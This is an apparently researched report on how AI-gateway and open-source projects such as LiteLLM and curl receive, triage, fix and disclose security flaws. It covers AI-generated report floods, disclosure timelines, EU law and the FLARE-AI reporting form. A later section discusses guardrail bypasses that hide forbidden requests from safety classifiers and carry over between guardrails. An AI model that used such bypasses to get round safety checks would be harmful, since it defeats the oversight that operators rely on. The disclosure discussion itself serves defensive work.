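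After the rewards rose, experienced testers shifted their attention to more valuable bugs and a few newcomers were unusually productive, but the number of new testers each month did not increase. Wang and colleagues suggest that many participants find bugs incidentally while using Google's products and hardly respond to higher pay, whereas professionals seek out higher rewards. Some of the productive newcomers may have come from other companies' programmes, so Google may have gained partly at those companies' expense.

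The main analysis stops at the end of 2024, before AI tools for writing bug reports became common. High rewards now also attract people who can generate a convincing report in minutes without checking it, and some programmes have stopped paying for reports.

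## Receiving and sorting reports

Someone must triage every report of a flaw, which means deciding whether it is valid, new, in scope and urgent. AI tools have made reports so easy to produce that some maintainers now spend most of their working day on triage and the repairs that follow.

### From the inbox to the person who fixes the flaw

A tester who finds that an ordinary user of a gateway can read another team's stored prompts needs a private way to report it, because a post in the project's public issue tracker would also inform attackers. Email works for a few reports, but it soon becomes hard to see which cases are still open. The maintainers of curl tried GitHub's private reporting system in February 2026 and went back to HackerOne on 1 March. Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads it, complained that GitHub emailed the full text of each report, gave the team no way to discuss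 a report without the reporter seeing, and didn't let the team publish rejected reports.

Someone should then acknowledge the report within a stated time, so the tester knows it arrived. Dholakia and Jaffer promise that LiteLLM will respond within five business days to reports sent through GitHub. According to Stenberg (2026), projects that issue their own CVE numbers, such as curl, also have to respond to some critical vulnerabilities within 72 hours.

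Next, a developer tries to reproduce the flaw on the version and settings that the tester named. Checking the manual also helps, since the curl project, for example, often receives reports of behaviour that its documentation already warns about. If the tester supplies a script that triggers the flaw, developers can reproduce the flaw faster and later turn the script into a regression test.

If the flaw is real, the developer looks for earlier reports with the same cause. Lee (2026), who runs triage at HackerOne, writes in *Navigating the AI Wave* that duplicates are especially common for open-source projects because many people run the same AI tools on the same code. A single organisation can also duplicate its own findings. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company lowered its count of reported flaws in November, partly because many were duplicates.

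The maintainer then sets the severity by asking what access an attacker needs, which installations are exposed and what the attacker gains. The curl team uses four levels, and treats a flaw as an ordinary bug if the conditions it needs are too unlikely to arise in practice. Reporters don't always accept this decision. In one case, when checking website certificates, curl wrongly accepted certain names that began with a dot, which the internet's normal naming system doesn't allow. The team fixed the bug in December 2025 but refused to issue a CVE. The reporter appealed to MITRE, the organisation that runs the CVE system. MITRE asked curl for its reasons three times before agreeing with the team on 24 June 2026.

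A confirmed flaw needs a named person to fix it and a date for checking that the fix is done. Otherwise people may forget it, as LiteLLM's staff did with the exposed key they never cancelled.

Finally, maintainers should tell the tester what they decided and why. The curl team publishes rejected reports as well as valid ones, so outsiders can challenge its decisions and later testers can see what it doesn't count as a vulnerability.

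### LiteLLM's password weakness

A report about LiteLLM's password storage shows what can go wrong when a report doesn't follow this path. A GitHub user filed it as a public issue, number 15484. The gateway stored each password as an unsalted hash, a code computed from the password alone. People with the same password had the same hash, and an attacker could match hashes against a precomputed table of common passwords.

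On its own, this weakness is dangerous only if an attacker can obtain the hashes, so a busy maintainer might reasonably give it a low priority. But two researchers at iO Digital connected it to two other defects, which together let any user log in with someone else's stored hash. A maintainer who checked how an attacker could obtain the hashes might have found those defects first.

LiteLLM fixed all three defects in version 1.83.0, which Dholakia and Jaffer announced on 30 March 2026. The project published its advisory on 3 April, according to a table by Tech Jacks Solutions. GitLab's copy, *GHSA-69x8-hrgq-fjj8* (2026), is dated 8 April.

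The announcement of the fix doesn't say when the user opened issue 15484, so the delay in days is uncertain. However, GitHub numbers a project's issues and proposed code changes in a single series, and LiteLLM's issue for planning its April work was number 24825, so people had opened about 9,300 issues and code changes in between. During that time, anyone could read about the weakness in the public tracker.

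### The cost of noise

Invalid reports make each real flaw more expensive to find. Suppose a project receives 100 reports a month, of which 5 are valid, and spends 1.5 hours on each. The triage cost per valid flaw is

100 × 1.5 / 5 = 30 hours

If the number of reports doubles but the project still finds only five flaws, triage takes 300 hours a month, about as much as two full-time employees work. The time spent per flaw rises to 60 hours.

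These figures are at the low end of curl's experience. According to a summary by CoClaw, about 5% of the reports curl received in the first half of 2025 described genuine vulnerabilities, and each report occupied three or four people for 30 minutes to three hours. That is 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report, or 30 to 240 hours per genuine vulnerability.

When a larger share of reports is valid, a project spends less triage time per flaw but can have more work in total. Suppose triaging 100 reports takes 150 hours, and fixing and announcing each flaw takes another 20. If 5 reports are valid, triage takes 30 hours per flaw and the total is 250 hours. If 20 are valid, triage falls to 7.5 hours per flaw, but the total rises to 550 hours because repairs take 400 hours instead of 100.

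### What happened to curl's reports

The curl project had both problems in 2026. By the time it announced in January that its bounty would end, it had received 20 reports that year, including seven within 16 hours. Some described real bugs but none a vulnerability, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* (2026). The bounty had paid more than $100,000 since 2019 and led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* reported that the maintainers nevertheless concluded it gave people "too strong incentives" to invent problems.

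Reports became less frequent after the bounty closed, though Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, noted that some worthless AI-generated ones still arrived. He couldn't tell whether the drop came from ending payment or from the move to GitHub, which happened at the same time.

The reports soon returned, even without a reward. In one April week the team received seven and confirmed one, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*. By late May it was getting more than one a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) describes their quality as higher than ever. Twelve confirmed vulnerabilities were already waiting for the next release. Stenberg was spending almost all his time checking claims, writing patches, tracing when each bug had entered the code and preparing advisories.

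The maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July, except from customers with support contracts. Stenberg considered the break a great success for the team. He said he would be surprised if it had helped attackers, but that it was too early to know.

The pause could have delayed the fix for a serious flaw, since a report sent at the start of July would have waited a month for anyone to read it. On 15 September, after the pause, a researcher at Anthropic reported a flaw that could let a malicious server run code on the computer of someone uploading a file to it. An attack would have needed several unlikely conditions, but the team rated the flaw's severity high. It confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. That release, on 14 October, fixed 22 vulnerabilities in all.

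By November 2026 the curl team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*. That month it received 45 reports in a single email from an Anthropic scanning service it had joined. The team accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and one got the problem backwards, so its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described. The 11% confirmation rate was below curl's average for the year, but the team had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability.

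### Reports across the bounty platforms

Other projects saw similar increases. HackerOne (2026) reported that submissions grew 76% in a year and reached a record in March. In the third quarter they were 130% above the previous year's level, according to Lee. According to *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* (Ng, 2026), HackenProof, a bounty platform for cryptocurrency projects, received about 6,100 reports a month in that quarter, 2.4 times as many as in December 2025.

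HackerOne said that the share of findings it confirmed as exploitable had stayed at about 25% despite the surge in reports through March, so the number of real flaws was also growing. Critical and high-severity flaws made up 32% of vulnerabilities, up from the usual 26% to 28%. A project that turns reports away would therefore miss more real flaws than it would have a year earlier.

### When repairs can't keep up

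HackerOne also said that its customers' rate of fixing flaws had improved by only 19% in a year, leaving a record backlog. Anthropic's search for vulnerabilities in open-source software shows the same problem in more detail. The company's Claude models produce candidate findings, and outside security companies check some of them before they reach maintainers.

The counts for late May come from eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026) and the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Anthropic (2026) gives the November counts on its disclosure page.

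| Stage | Late May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Candidate findings** | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| **Confirmed by outside reviewers** | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| **Reported to maintainers** | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| **Patched** | 97 | 629 |

Over five months, the share of reported findings with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%. But Anthropic sent about 3,500 more reports while maintainers produced about 530 more patches, so the number of findings without a patch tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the rest, even if Anthropic sent no new reports.

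Not all of the 4,458 reports need a patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports without an outside check, and these may include false positives. Some other reports describe real bugs that the maintainers don't consider worth fixing. Anthropic may also have missed some patches, since it counts only those it has traced. The November figures exclude duplicates that Anthropic had counted earlier, so the comparison with May is approximate.

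Even so, maintainers said they were struggling to keep up. Some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*, and a serious bug took about two weeks to fix on average. A small project that can work on only one such bug at a time could fix about 26 a year, so it would fall behind if it received one a week.

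Human review limits how quickly Anthropic can send reports, and findings can become outdated while they wait. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, found 18 vulnerabilities that the projects had patched before Anthropic reported them. Hiring more reviewers would reduce the number of outdated reports, but it would also give maintainers more work.

The Atlantic Council therefore argued that looking for flaws will do little good unless projects can respond to them. It recommended more direct support for maintainers and called $12.5 million in grants from AI and technology companies a real start. The Linux Foundation announced the grants in March to help open-source projects triage the new reports and fix the flaws.

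### Whom each remedy shuts out

Most projects can't hire enough people to read every report, so they try to reduce the number of reports or the work each one takes. Each method discourages some people with valid findings from submitting them.

| Remedy | Who may be shut out |
|---|---|
| **Identity checks** | Testers who want to stay anonymous |
| **Minimum reputation** | Newcomers |
| **Deposits or fees** | Testers with little money, or with a finding they can't be sure of |
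| **Caps on submissions** | Testers who find many flaws |
| **Automated triage** | Testers whose valid reports resemble bad ones |
| **No payment** | Testers who need to earn a living from the work |
| **A required fix** | Testers who can find a flaw but can't repair it |

HackerOne now checks people's identities before they can submit reports to a bounty program. This makes it harder for someone to return under a new name after a ban, but many people who report flaws to curl use pseudonyms. HackerOne has kept its Vulnerability Discovery Programs open to everyone, so an anonymous tester can still report a flaw to a project that has such a program.

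Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript programs, began filtering reporters by reputation after receiving more than 30 reports in a month. It first required a minimum score based on the quality of a person's past reports, but still let newcomers submit a few. On 19 February it closed the form to newcomers and told them to contact the team through a chat service, according to Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026). Newcomers can still report flaws this way, but someone has to handle each conversation by hand.

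A fee can discourage careless reports without excluding people based on their identity or track record. Suppose a bounty pays $500 for a valid report and charges $50 to submit one. Someone who sends unchecked AI output with a 5% chance of being right loses $25 on average, while a careful tester with an 80% chance gains $350. In October, Firedancer, a software project for the Solana cryptocurrency, began making testers destroy one unit of the currency for each report they want considered for a bounty. Testers lose it even if the report is a duplicate, which a careful tester often can't predict. A refundable deposit would be fairer to careful testers.

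LiteLLM couldn't sensibly charge a fee for every report. It pays nothing for flaws that require an account, so anyone who reported one would lose money. Firedancer's rule avoids this problem because it covers only reports that seek a reward.

Apple limited the number of reports each researcher could submit and imposed a 30-day wait, although researchers can ask for a higher limit. Bynario, an Italian startup, then used ChatGPT to find a macOS flaw that could give an attacker full control of a computer, but couldn't report it because Apple had blocked its submissions. The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported* says Bynario's chief executive estimated that the flaw would sell for $100,000 to $200,000 on the black market. Apple has since contacted Bynario. A cap limits the workload but can also block serious reports, so a project that uses one should let people report a critical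 flaw after they reach it.

Automated triage lets a project keep accepting reports from everyone. HackenProof said in October that AI handled 70% of its submissions without human help, and HackerOne's agents process close to half of its reports. Lee says they match or beat human analysts on clear-cut cases such as spam and duplicates. However, overall accuracy can hide the most serious mistakes. If only 5 of 100 reports are valid, a program that rejects them all is 95% accurate. A project should therefore have people recheck a random sample of the rejected reports and count the valid ones. HackerOne sends a closed report to a person if the researcher comments on it, but this helps only researchers who know to object.

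Asking for a tested fix reduces the work of repair as well as triage. In his advice to researchers, Stenberg asks for a short explanation written by a person, a script that demonstrates the flaw, and a patch. He says even a patch that gets 80% of the way is valuable. Developers still have to review it, because a patch can be wrong, like the backwards repair in the November batch, or can close only one of several routes to the flaw. Requiring a fix would also exclude people who test a hosted guardrail without seeing its code. A gateway project could accept reports without a fix and pay a bonus for those that include a good one.

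Since 26 October, the curl team has tried to share the work by handling low- and medium-severity flaws in public. Anyone can now help assess a report, write the fix or look for similar mistakes in nearby code. Attackers can read the reports too, sometimes weeks before a release contains the fix. Stenberg accepts that risk for these flaws, and thinks a serious one is unlikely to appear in public by mistake because researchers almost never understate the severity of what they find.

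That reasoning is riskier for a gateway. The person who opened LiteLLM's issue 15484 reported a real weakness in its password storage, but the greater danger came from two other defects that nobody had yet connected to it. A gateway project that copies curl's policy should therefore keep reports about passwords, keys and user roles private until someone has checked whether other defects make the reported weakness more dangerous.

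## Fixing a flaw and announcing it

Once a maintainer confirms a flaw, operators need the fix before attackers learn how to exploit the flaw. Maintainers and testers usually try to achieve this through coordinated disclosure, in which the tester reports the flaw privately and both publish it on an agreed date, normally after a fix exists.

### From private report to upgraded server

Suppose a tester finds that strangers can read a gateway's database. The tester tells the maintainer privately and proposes a date for making the flaw public. The maintainer writes a fix, releases it in a new version and publishes an advisory. The advisory should describe any workaround for operators who can't upgrade immediately.

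Shared databases then copy the advisory. GitHub keeps one for open-source packages, OSV combines entries from several sources, and the CVE list holds the official record for each numbered vulnerability. Many operators never read a project's own notices and rely on tools that check their installed software against these databases. Those tools won't alert them to an advisory that hasn't reached the databases.

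The last step is installing the upgrade, which the maintainer of self-hosted software can't do for operators. Until an operator upgrades or applies a workaround, their server is as vulnerable as it was before the report, and more people know about the flaw.

A deadline stops a slow maintainer from keeping the tester silent indefinitely. Organisations that handle many reports have long set different deadlines. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally publishes 45 days after it first tries to contact the maintainer, whether or not a fix exists. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. If the fix arrives in time, the team generally waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users can upgrade. The Zero Day Initiative, which organises Pwn2Own, allows 120 days.

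These periods are shorter when secrecy protects fewer people. Project Zero allows seven days if attackers are already using the flaw, and CERT may also publish early in that case. Since 2022, the Zero Day Initiative has given vendors 30 to 90 days for flaws left by a faulty patch, depending on the severity of the flaw and how much protection the patch provides. A gateway project could adopt a similar rule, since attackers can study an incomplete fix, like some of LiteLLM's, to learn where to look.

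The risk of waiting also depends on how likely someone else is to find the same flaw. If that chance were 1% a day, the cumulative chance would reach 36% after 45 days, 60% after 90 and 70% after 120. Nobody knows the true rate for a given flaw, but AI tools that read code probably raise it. A gateway maintainer who can release a fix within days therefore has little reason to use the whole period.

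### The timeline of CVE-2026-42208

CVE-2026-42208 was a SQL injection flaw in the code that LiteLLM uses to check a caller's key. The gateway put text supplied by the caller directly into a database query, so an attacker without a valid key could change the query. The attacker could then read the database, including stored credentials, and might have been able to alter it. OSV's *GHSA-r75f-5x8p-qvmc* (2026) credits the discovery to Tencent's YunDing Security Lab and lists 15 affected releases, from 1.81.16 to 1.83.6.

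The report came through LiteLLM's bug bounty, which had opened about three weeks before the fix appeared, so the repair took about three weeks at most. Dholakia and Jaffer say they released the fix before the advisory so that users could install it as soon as they learned of the flaw.

| Time in 2026 (UTC) | Event | Time since the advisory |
|---|---|---|
| **19 April** | LiteLLM releases the fix | |
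| **20 April, 21:14** | LiteLLM publishes an advisory in its own repository | 0 |
| **24 April, 16:17** | GitHub adds the advisory to its global database | 3 days 19 hours |
| **25 April, 05:04** | GitHub reserves a CVE number | 4 days 8 hours |
| **26 April, 04:24** | The security company Sysdig sees the first exploitation attempt | 5 days 7 hours |
| **8 May, 03:38** | The CVE record becomes public | 17 days 6 hours |

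Also on 8 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its KEV catalog, a public list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. CISA set a deadline of 11 May for the required action, according to NIST's *CVE-2026-42208 Detail*. Its deadlines bind US federal civilian agencies, though other organisations often follow them.

Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-42208*, reports that the first attempt came 36 hours and 7 minutes after disclosure. Clark, who directs threat research at Sysdig, counted from when the advisory entered GitHub's global database, because automated tools can pick it up from that point. Operators who watched LiteLLM's repository had more than five days' warning.

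If an advisory is equally likely to appear at any point in the week, an organisation that upgrades at one fixed time each week has a 76% chance of upgrading before the first attempt with 127 hours' warning, but only a 21% chance with 36 hours'. Operators whose tools relied on the public CVE record got no warning until 12 days after the attempt. The KEV catalog couldn't have helped them sooner, because CISA lists a flaw only after evidence of exploitation. Clark therefore advises operators to treat a critical GitHub advisory as urgently as a KEV entry.

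The attacker went straight to the three tables that held the gateway's keys, the providers' credentials and the server's settings. The requests also followed LiteLLM's table-naming convention, which suggested to Clark that the attacker had read the public code or used an AI model. He thought the advisory and the public code were enough to mount the attack without a published demonstration.

Sysdig saw no sign that the attacker used any stolen keys, and Clark doesn't claim a confirmed compromise. SecurityWeek's *Fresh LiteLLM Vulnerability Exploited Shortly After Disclosure* goes beyond this evidence when it describes attackers exploiting the flaw to access database tables. But Sysdig could report only the traffic it captured, so someone may have attacked another gateway earlier.

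Publishing in this order gave every operator a safe version to install before attackers could read in the advisory where to look. Operators who couldn't upgrade could use the advisory's workaround and turn off the gateway's error logs. This blocked the route to the vulnerable query but left them without records that help diagnose faults.

Upgrading doesn't cancel keys that an attacker has already copied. Dholakia and Jaffer recommended that operators check their database's query history if an untrusted network could have reached the gateway. Clark advised operators of gateways exposed to the internet to replace every key and credential, even without evidence of theft. His advice takes more work but is safer, because a server may not have kept a complete query history.

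The advisory also could not make people upgrade. In the three months to mid-November, pepy.tech counted millions of downloads of LiteLLM 1.82.6 and 1.83.0, both of which contain the flaw, though many of these downloads will not have gone to running gateways. Attackers remained interested in LiteLLM. In June, CISA added another LiteLLM flaw to the catalog, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)*.

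### When the fix reveals the flaw

A company that sells closed software usually ships a fix as compiled code, which is hard for people to read. Attackers can still compare the old and new versions, but doing so takes skill and time. In an open-source project, anyone can see which lines changed. If a fix adds a permission check to a function that edits users' accounts, an attacker can see that the previous release lacked one.

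A fix can reveal a flaw to attackers before the release. If maintainers add the fix to the public code on Monday and publish the package on Thursday, attackers have three days to exploit the flaw before operators can install an official fix. GitHub lets maintainers avoid this by preparing the fix in a private copy of the repository and making it public just before the release. Fewer people can then review the fix, so maintainers should ask the person who reported the flaw to test it.

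Even with good timing, people have to upgrade after the fix becomes public. Maintainers can try to protect them in several ways.

A maintainer can release a fix quietly, without mentioning security. This may delay the many attackers who follow advisories and won't read every change in a busy project. But it also keeps operators from seeing that the upgrade is urgent, so they may put it off for months. Quiet fixes are becoming less effective as AI tools make it easier to check every public change for a hidden security fix. LiteLLM left about a day between release and advisory, which gave operators who upgraded promptly a small head start. A gap of several weeks would mainly help attackers who read code.

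A maintainer could tell large users, such as cloud companies, hospitals or banks, about a flaw before everyone else. OpenAI gave this kind of advance notice when it briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre about the PHP flaw. This protects many people quickly if a few organisations run most of the servers. But each extra recipient might leak the details. If 50 organisations each have an independent 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Small operators also get less time to prepare than their larger competitors.

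A maintainer can instead announce only the date and severity of a coming fix. In October 2022 the developers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, gave a week's notice of a critical fix. Operators could find their affected servers and arrange to have staff available, while attackers learned little about where to look. By release day the developers had lowered the rating from critical to high, so some of that preparation was unnecessary.

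**Automatic updates** help operators who would never read an advisory, but they also install bad releases. Any server that updated during the 46 minutes when the two malicious LiteLLM releases were available in March could have installed one. Accepting only releases that are at least a day old reduces this risk. That rule would have skipped both malicious versions and still installed the fix for CVE-2026-42208 about five days before the first attempt to exploit it that Sysdig saw. The rule works only if someone spots a malicious release within the day. Operators should also try each update on a test server first, because LiteLLM upgrades have sometimes changed access rights or caused crashes.

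The maintainer can prepare the release, the advisory and the CVE record together and publish them within an hour or so of each other. Operators then hear about the flaw at about the same time, whichever source they follow. This would have removed the worst delays in LiteLLM's case. According to the official CVE record, GitHub reserved the CVE number more than four days after LiteLLM's advisory and published the record 13 days after that. Maintainers can request a number while they are still writing the fix, although they depend on others to process the entry.

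For a serious gateway flaw that attackers can exploit without an account, simultaneous publication with a few days' notice of the date seems best. It treats operators equally and reveals little in advance. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maintainer should skip the notice and release the fix or a workaround as soon as it is ready.

### What EU law requires

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the European Union. Its reporting duties for manufacturers took effect on 11 September 2026, and the whole Act will apply from 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act implementation* calendar.

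Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), the Act's official text, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send:

- an early warning within 24 hours;
- a fuller notification within 72 hours, with any measures users can take;
- a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available.

Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, with a final report due a month after the 72-hour notification. The manufacturer sends all notifications and reports through one online platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users, and if it doesn't do so in time, the national team may inform them itself.

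According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a vulnerability is "actively exploited" if reliable evidence shows that an attacker has used it maliciously against a system whose owner had not agreed to this. A tester's successful attack on a private copy doesn't trigger the reporting deadline, however serious the flaw. *Vulnerability Coordination* (2024) compares actively exploited vulnerabilities with "known exploited" ones in the US system. CISA publishes its catalog of the latter, whereas an EU notification goes first to the authorities.

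The first deadline depends on when the manufacturer becomes aware of the exploitation. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide, the Commission considers a manufacturer aware once an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty. The platform opened without a field for recording that moment for exploited vulnerabilities, according to the guide, so manufacturers need to keep their own evidence.

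CVE-2026-42208 shows why it can be hard to determine when a developer became aware. Had the duty applied in April, BerriAI, LiteLLM's developer, might have become aware when Sysdig published its findings on 27 April. But those findings described attempts without a confirmed compromise, so BerriAI could have argued that it lacked reliable evidence until CISA's entry on 8 May. Both dates came after the fix and the advisory, so a notification would have done little for LiteLLM's users. The duty should help more when attackers discover a flaw first and no fix exists.

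BerriAI doesn't have to report that case now if it knew of the exploitation before September. According to ENISA, the duty doesn't cover exploitation that a manufacturer already knew about when the rules took effect. It does cover new exploitation of an old product. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary, *CRA reporting obligations*, explains that manufacturers must report this even for products they no longer support.

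The platform could become a target because it collects details of flaws that may not yet have a fix. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, a national team can delay sharing a notification with its counterparts on security grounds, and in particularly exceptional circumstances ENISA at first receives only part of the information.

### Which open-source projects the Act covers

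The Act applies to open-source software when someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity. Signs of commercial activity include charging for the software, selling support at a profit, and using the software as a platform for selling other services. Donations don't count if the developer doesn't intend to make a profit. The Act doesn't apply to people who contribute code to projects they aren't responsible for.

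BerriAI sells a commercial licence for some of LiteLLM's features, so it probably counts as the manufacturer of the paid edition if it supplies customers in the EU. Whether it also counts as the manufacturer of the free gateway depends on how closely the authorities think the gateway is tied to those sales.

The Act places lighter duties on open-source software stewards. These are organisations, such as some foundations, that give lasting support to free software intended for commercial use and play a main role in keeping it viable. A foundation that maintains a free guardrail for companies to build into their products could qualify. Under Article 24, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, stewards must have a security policy that covers handling vulnerabilities and must cooperate with the authorities. They must also report actively exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that they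 are involved in developing the software.

Official pages differ on whether the stewards' reporting duty has begun. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* says all entities must now report, while ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* says manufacturers report now and stewards do so "once applicable". ENISA's wording matches the dates better, because the manufacturers' duty comes from Article 14, which took effect in September, and the stewards' duty comes from Article 24, which should apply from December 2027.

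It is also unclear how much support makes an organisation a steward. The Commission's July guidance didn't exempt organisations that provide only incidental support, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*. A company that hosts a guardrail project and occasionally pays for repairs may therefore need legal advice.

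Another rule may help gateway maintainers. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in an open-source component of its product must report it to the component's maintainer and share the code for any fix it has written. A company that builds LiteLLM into its own product, for example, couldn't fix a vulnerability in its own copy without telling LiteLLM's maintainers. The rule could also add to a maintainer's backlog if several companies report the same flaw.

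### Why guardrail bypasses fit poorly

In an advisory for a gateway vulnerability, a maintainer can tell operators that version 1.83.6 has the flaw and version 1.83.7 doesn't. Maintainers can rarely say this about a guardrail bypass, because retraining the guardrail may not stop every variation of the attack. Retraining may also cause new false alarms, which may lead some operators to keep the old version.

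A bypass that hides a forbidden request from one guardrail may also work on several others, because their developers used similar training data or built on the same model. If one developer fixes the bypass and publishes the details, users of the other guardrails are exposed. To prevent this, a tester has to find every affected developer and persuade them all to agree on one publication date.

Many bypasses never get a CVE number, because the CVE system identifies defects in specific products, and a guardrail that misses some wordings may only be showing an error rate that its developer already accepts. Without a number, tools that alert operators to vulnerable software have nothing to match. A bypass caused by a defect in the surrounding code is easier to classify, because the maintainer can name the affected versions.

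European reporting rules raise a similar problem. The final report on an exploited vulnerability is due 14 days after a corrective measure becomes available. If a bypass counted as a vulnerability under the Act, someone would have to decide whether a new classifier that stops 90% of the bypass's variants was a corrective measure.

A guardrail maintainer can still publish a useful advisory by reporting bypass and false-alarm rates. For example, if a test set contains 200 variants of a bypass, the maintainer could report that 120 got through the old version and eight get through the new one, and that false alarms rose from 0.1% to 0.2% of ordinary requests. Operators could then decide whether to upgrade, change their thresholds or add another check. The maintainer could publicly describe the type of disguise the bypass uses but share the full text only with other affected developers, since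 attackers could use a published example immediately.

### Proposals for reporting AI flaws

The 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by MIT researcher Shayne Longpre and many co-authors, proposed a system for disclosing flaws in general-purpose AI. It proposed standard reports and rules of conduct for testers, and called on AI companies to accept reports of a broad range of flaws and protect testers legally. It also recommended shared infrastructure for sending each report to everyone the flaw might affect.

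In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) turned much of this into working software. They first compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Some AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. The forms ranged from seven fields to 53. To identify the model, most asked only for its name, although developers also need to know its version and how the tester accessed it. They found little evidence that AI companies shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

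FLARE-AI is an open-source form that produces one report for many recipients. The tester first answers whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Even possessing evidence of such material can be a crime, so the form directs testers to the proper authorities in those cases and doesn't transmit the report. For other flaws, the answers determine which questions follow. Six fields are required, and a tester can fill in up to 30.

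The software then generates the report in a format that other programs can process. The tester can download it without leaving a copy on FLARE-AI's server, or send it to selected developers, government agencies and public databases. A tester who found a bypass that worked on three companies' guardrails could fill in one form instead of three. Several organisations have committed to receiving reports this way, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took part in the design.

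It is not yet known whether FLARE-AI gets flaws fixed sooner. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting flaws they had already found, and their comments led to clearer terms and better options. Longpre and colleagues leave the effect on reporting rates and triage for later study. They also warn that attackers might target a system that gathers information about unfixed flaws, and that small developers may struggle to connect to it.

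Easy distribution could add to the flood of bad reports, since one false claim written by an AI tool could reach dozens of overworked teams at once. People would also still have to handle the hardest part of coordination, which is agreeing when to publish. Three companies may receive the same bypass on the same morning, but the slowest may need months longer than the fastest to fix it.

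## Whether open scrutiny finds serious flaws earlier

Opening a gateway to outside testers takes a maintainer's time and helps some attackers. This is easier to justify if outsiders find serious flaws earlier than the developer's staff and hired auditors would have alone. Whether they do depends partly on which of several meanings of "earlier" one measures.

### Three ways to measure "earlier"

The most obvious measure is a flaw's age when someone reports it. CVE-2026-42208, the database flaw in LiteLLM's key check, first appeared in version 1.81.16. Version 1.82.3, four releases later, came out on 17 March 2026. LiteLLM released the fix on 19 April, when the flaw was at least 33 days old.

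The average age of discovered flaws can mislead because it leaves out the flaws nobody has found. Suppose two gateways each contain ten flaws that are five years old. Testers of the first gateway find eight of them. Testers of the second find none, but do find a flaw from last month. The second gateway has the lower average age, even though ten of its old flaws remain undiscovered, compared with two in the first.

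Another measure is whether someone reported the flaw before an attacker used it. This is closer to what operators care about, but undetected attacks make a project's record look better than it is.

Operators also care how soon a fix is running on their servers. LiteLLM's developers can't see most of the servers that other people host, so the date of the fixed release has to serve as a substitute. It is the earliest date an operator could have been safe.

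The measures can conflict. LiteLLM's staff exposed a master key in May 2026 and noticed the exposure about five months before an attacker used the key to publish a malicious release. Closed review succeeded if judged by the flaw's age at discovery and by who found it first. But nobody cancelled the key, so the early discovery did not protect users.

### The March package compromise

LiteLLM's worst incident of the spring happened before it had a bug bounty. On 24 March, attackers bypassed the project's normal release process and uploaded two altered versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to the Python package index. Dholakia and Jaffer suspected that the attackers got in through Trivy, a previously compromised security scanner that LiteLLM's build system ran. The altered packages collected passwords and cloud credentials and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

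The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026) credits an outsider, Callum McMahon of the company FutureSearch, with raising the alarm. He found that the two compromised versions had no matching release in LiteLLM's public repository. The package had drawn attention by crashing inside a code editor. According to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*, a mistake in the malware made it start new processes endlessly until the machine failed. Without that mistake, the malware might have collected credentials for much longer.

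This malware was only in LiteLLM's packages, so nobody could have found it by reading the public source code. But anyone could confirm the tampering by comparing that code with the package they had downloaded. LiteLLM later made the same comparison for its releases from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 and found them clean. Customers of a closed product usually have nothing to compare their copy with.

The index removed the packages in well under an hour, but that was still too slow for many users. In August the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security. That number suggests how widespread the theft was, but a company's domain appearing in the archive doesn't prove that anyone later broke into its systems.

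### LiteLLM's other flaws of 2026

The table lists the March compromise with the better-documented flaws and incidents that followed. A dash in the last column means that neither the maintainer's notice nor the finder's account describes an attack, though one may still have occurred.

| Flaw | Releases affected | Finder and route | Fix released | Made public | First known attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
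| **March package compromise** | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | Attackers; McMahon then noticed | Removed 24 March | 24 March | 24 March |
| **CVE-2026-35030**, a login bypass | Before 1.83.0 | Veria Labs, hired audit | 30 March | Early April | – |
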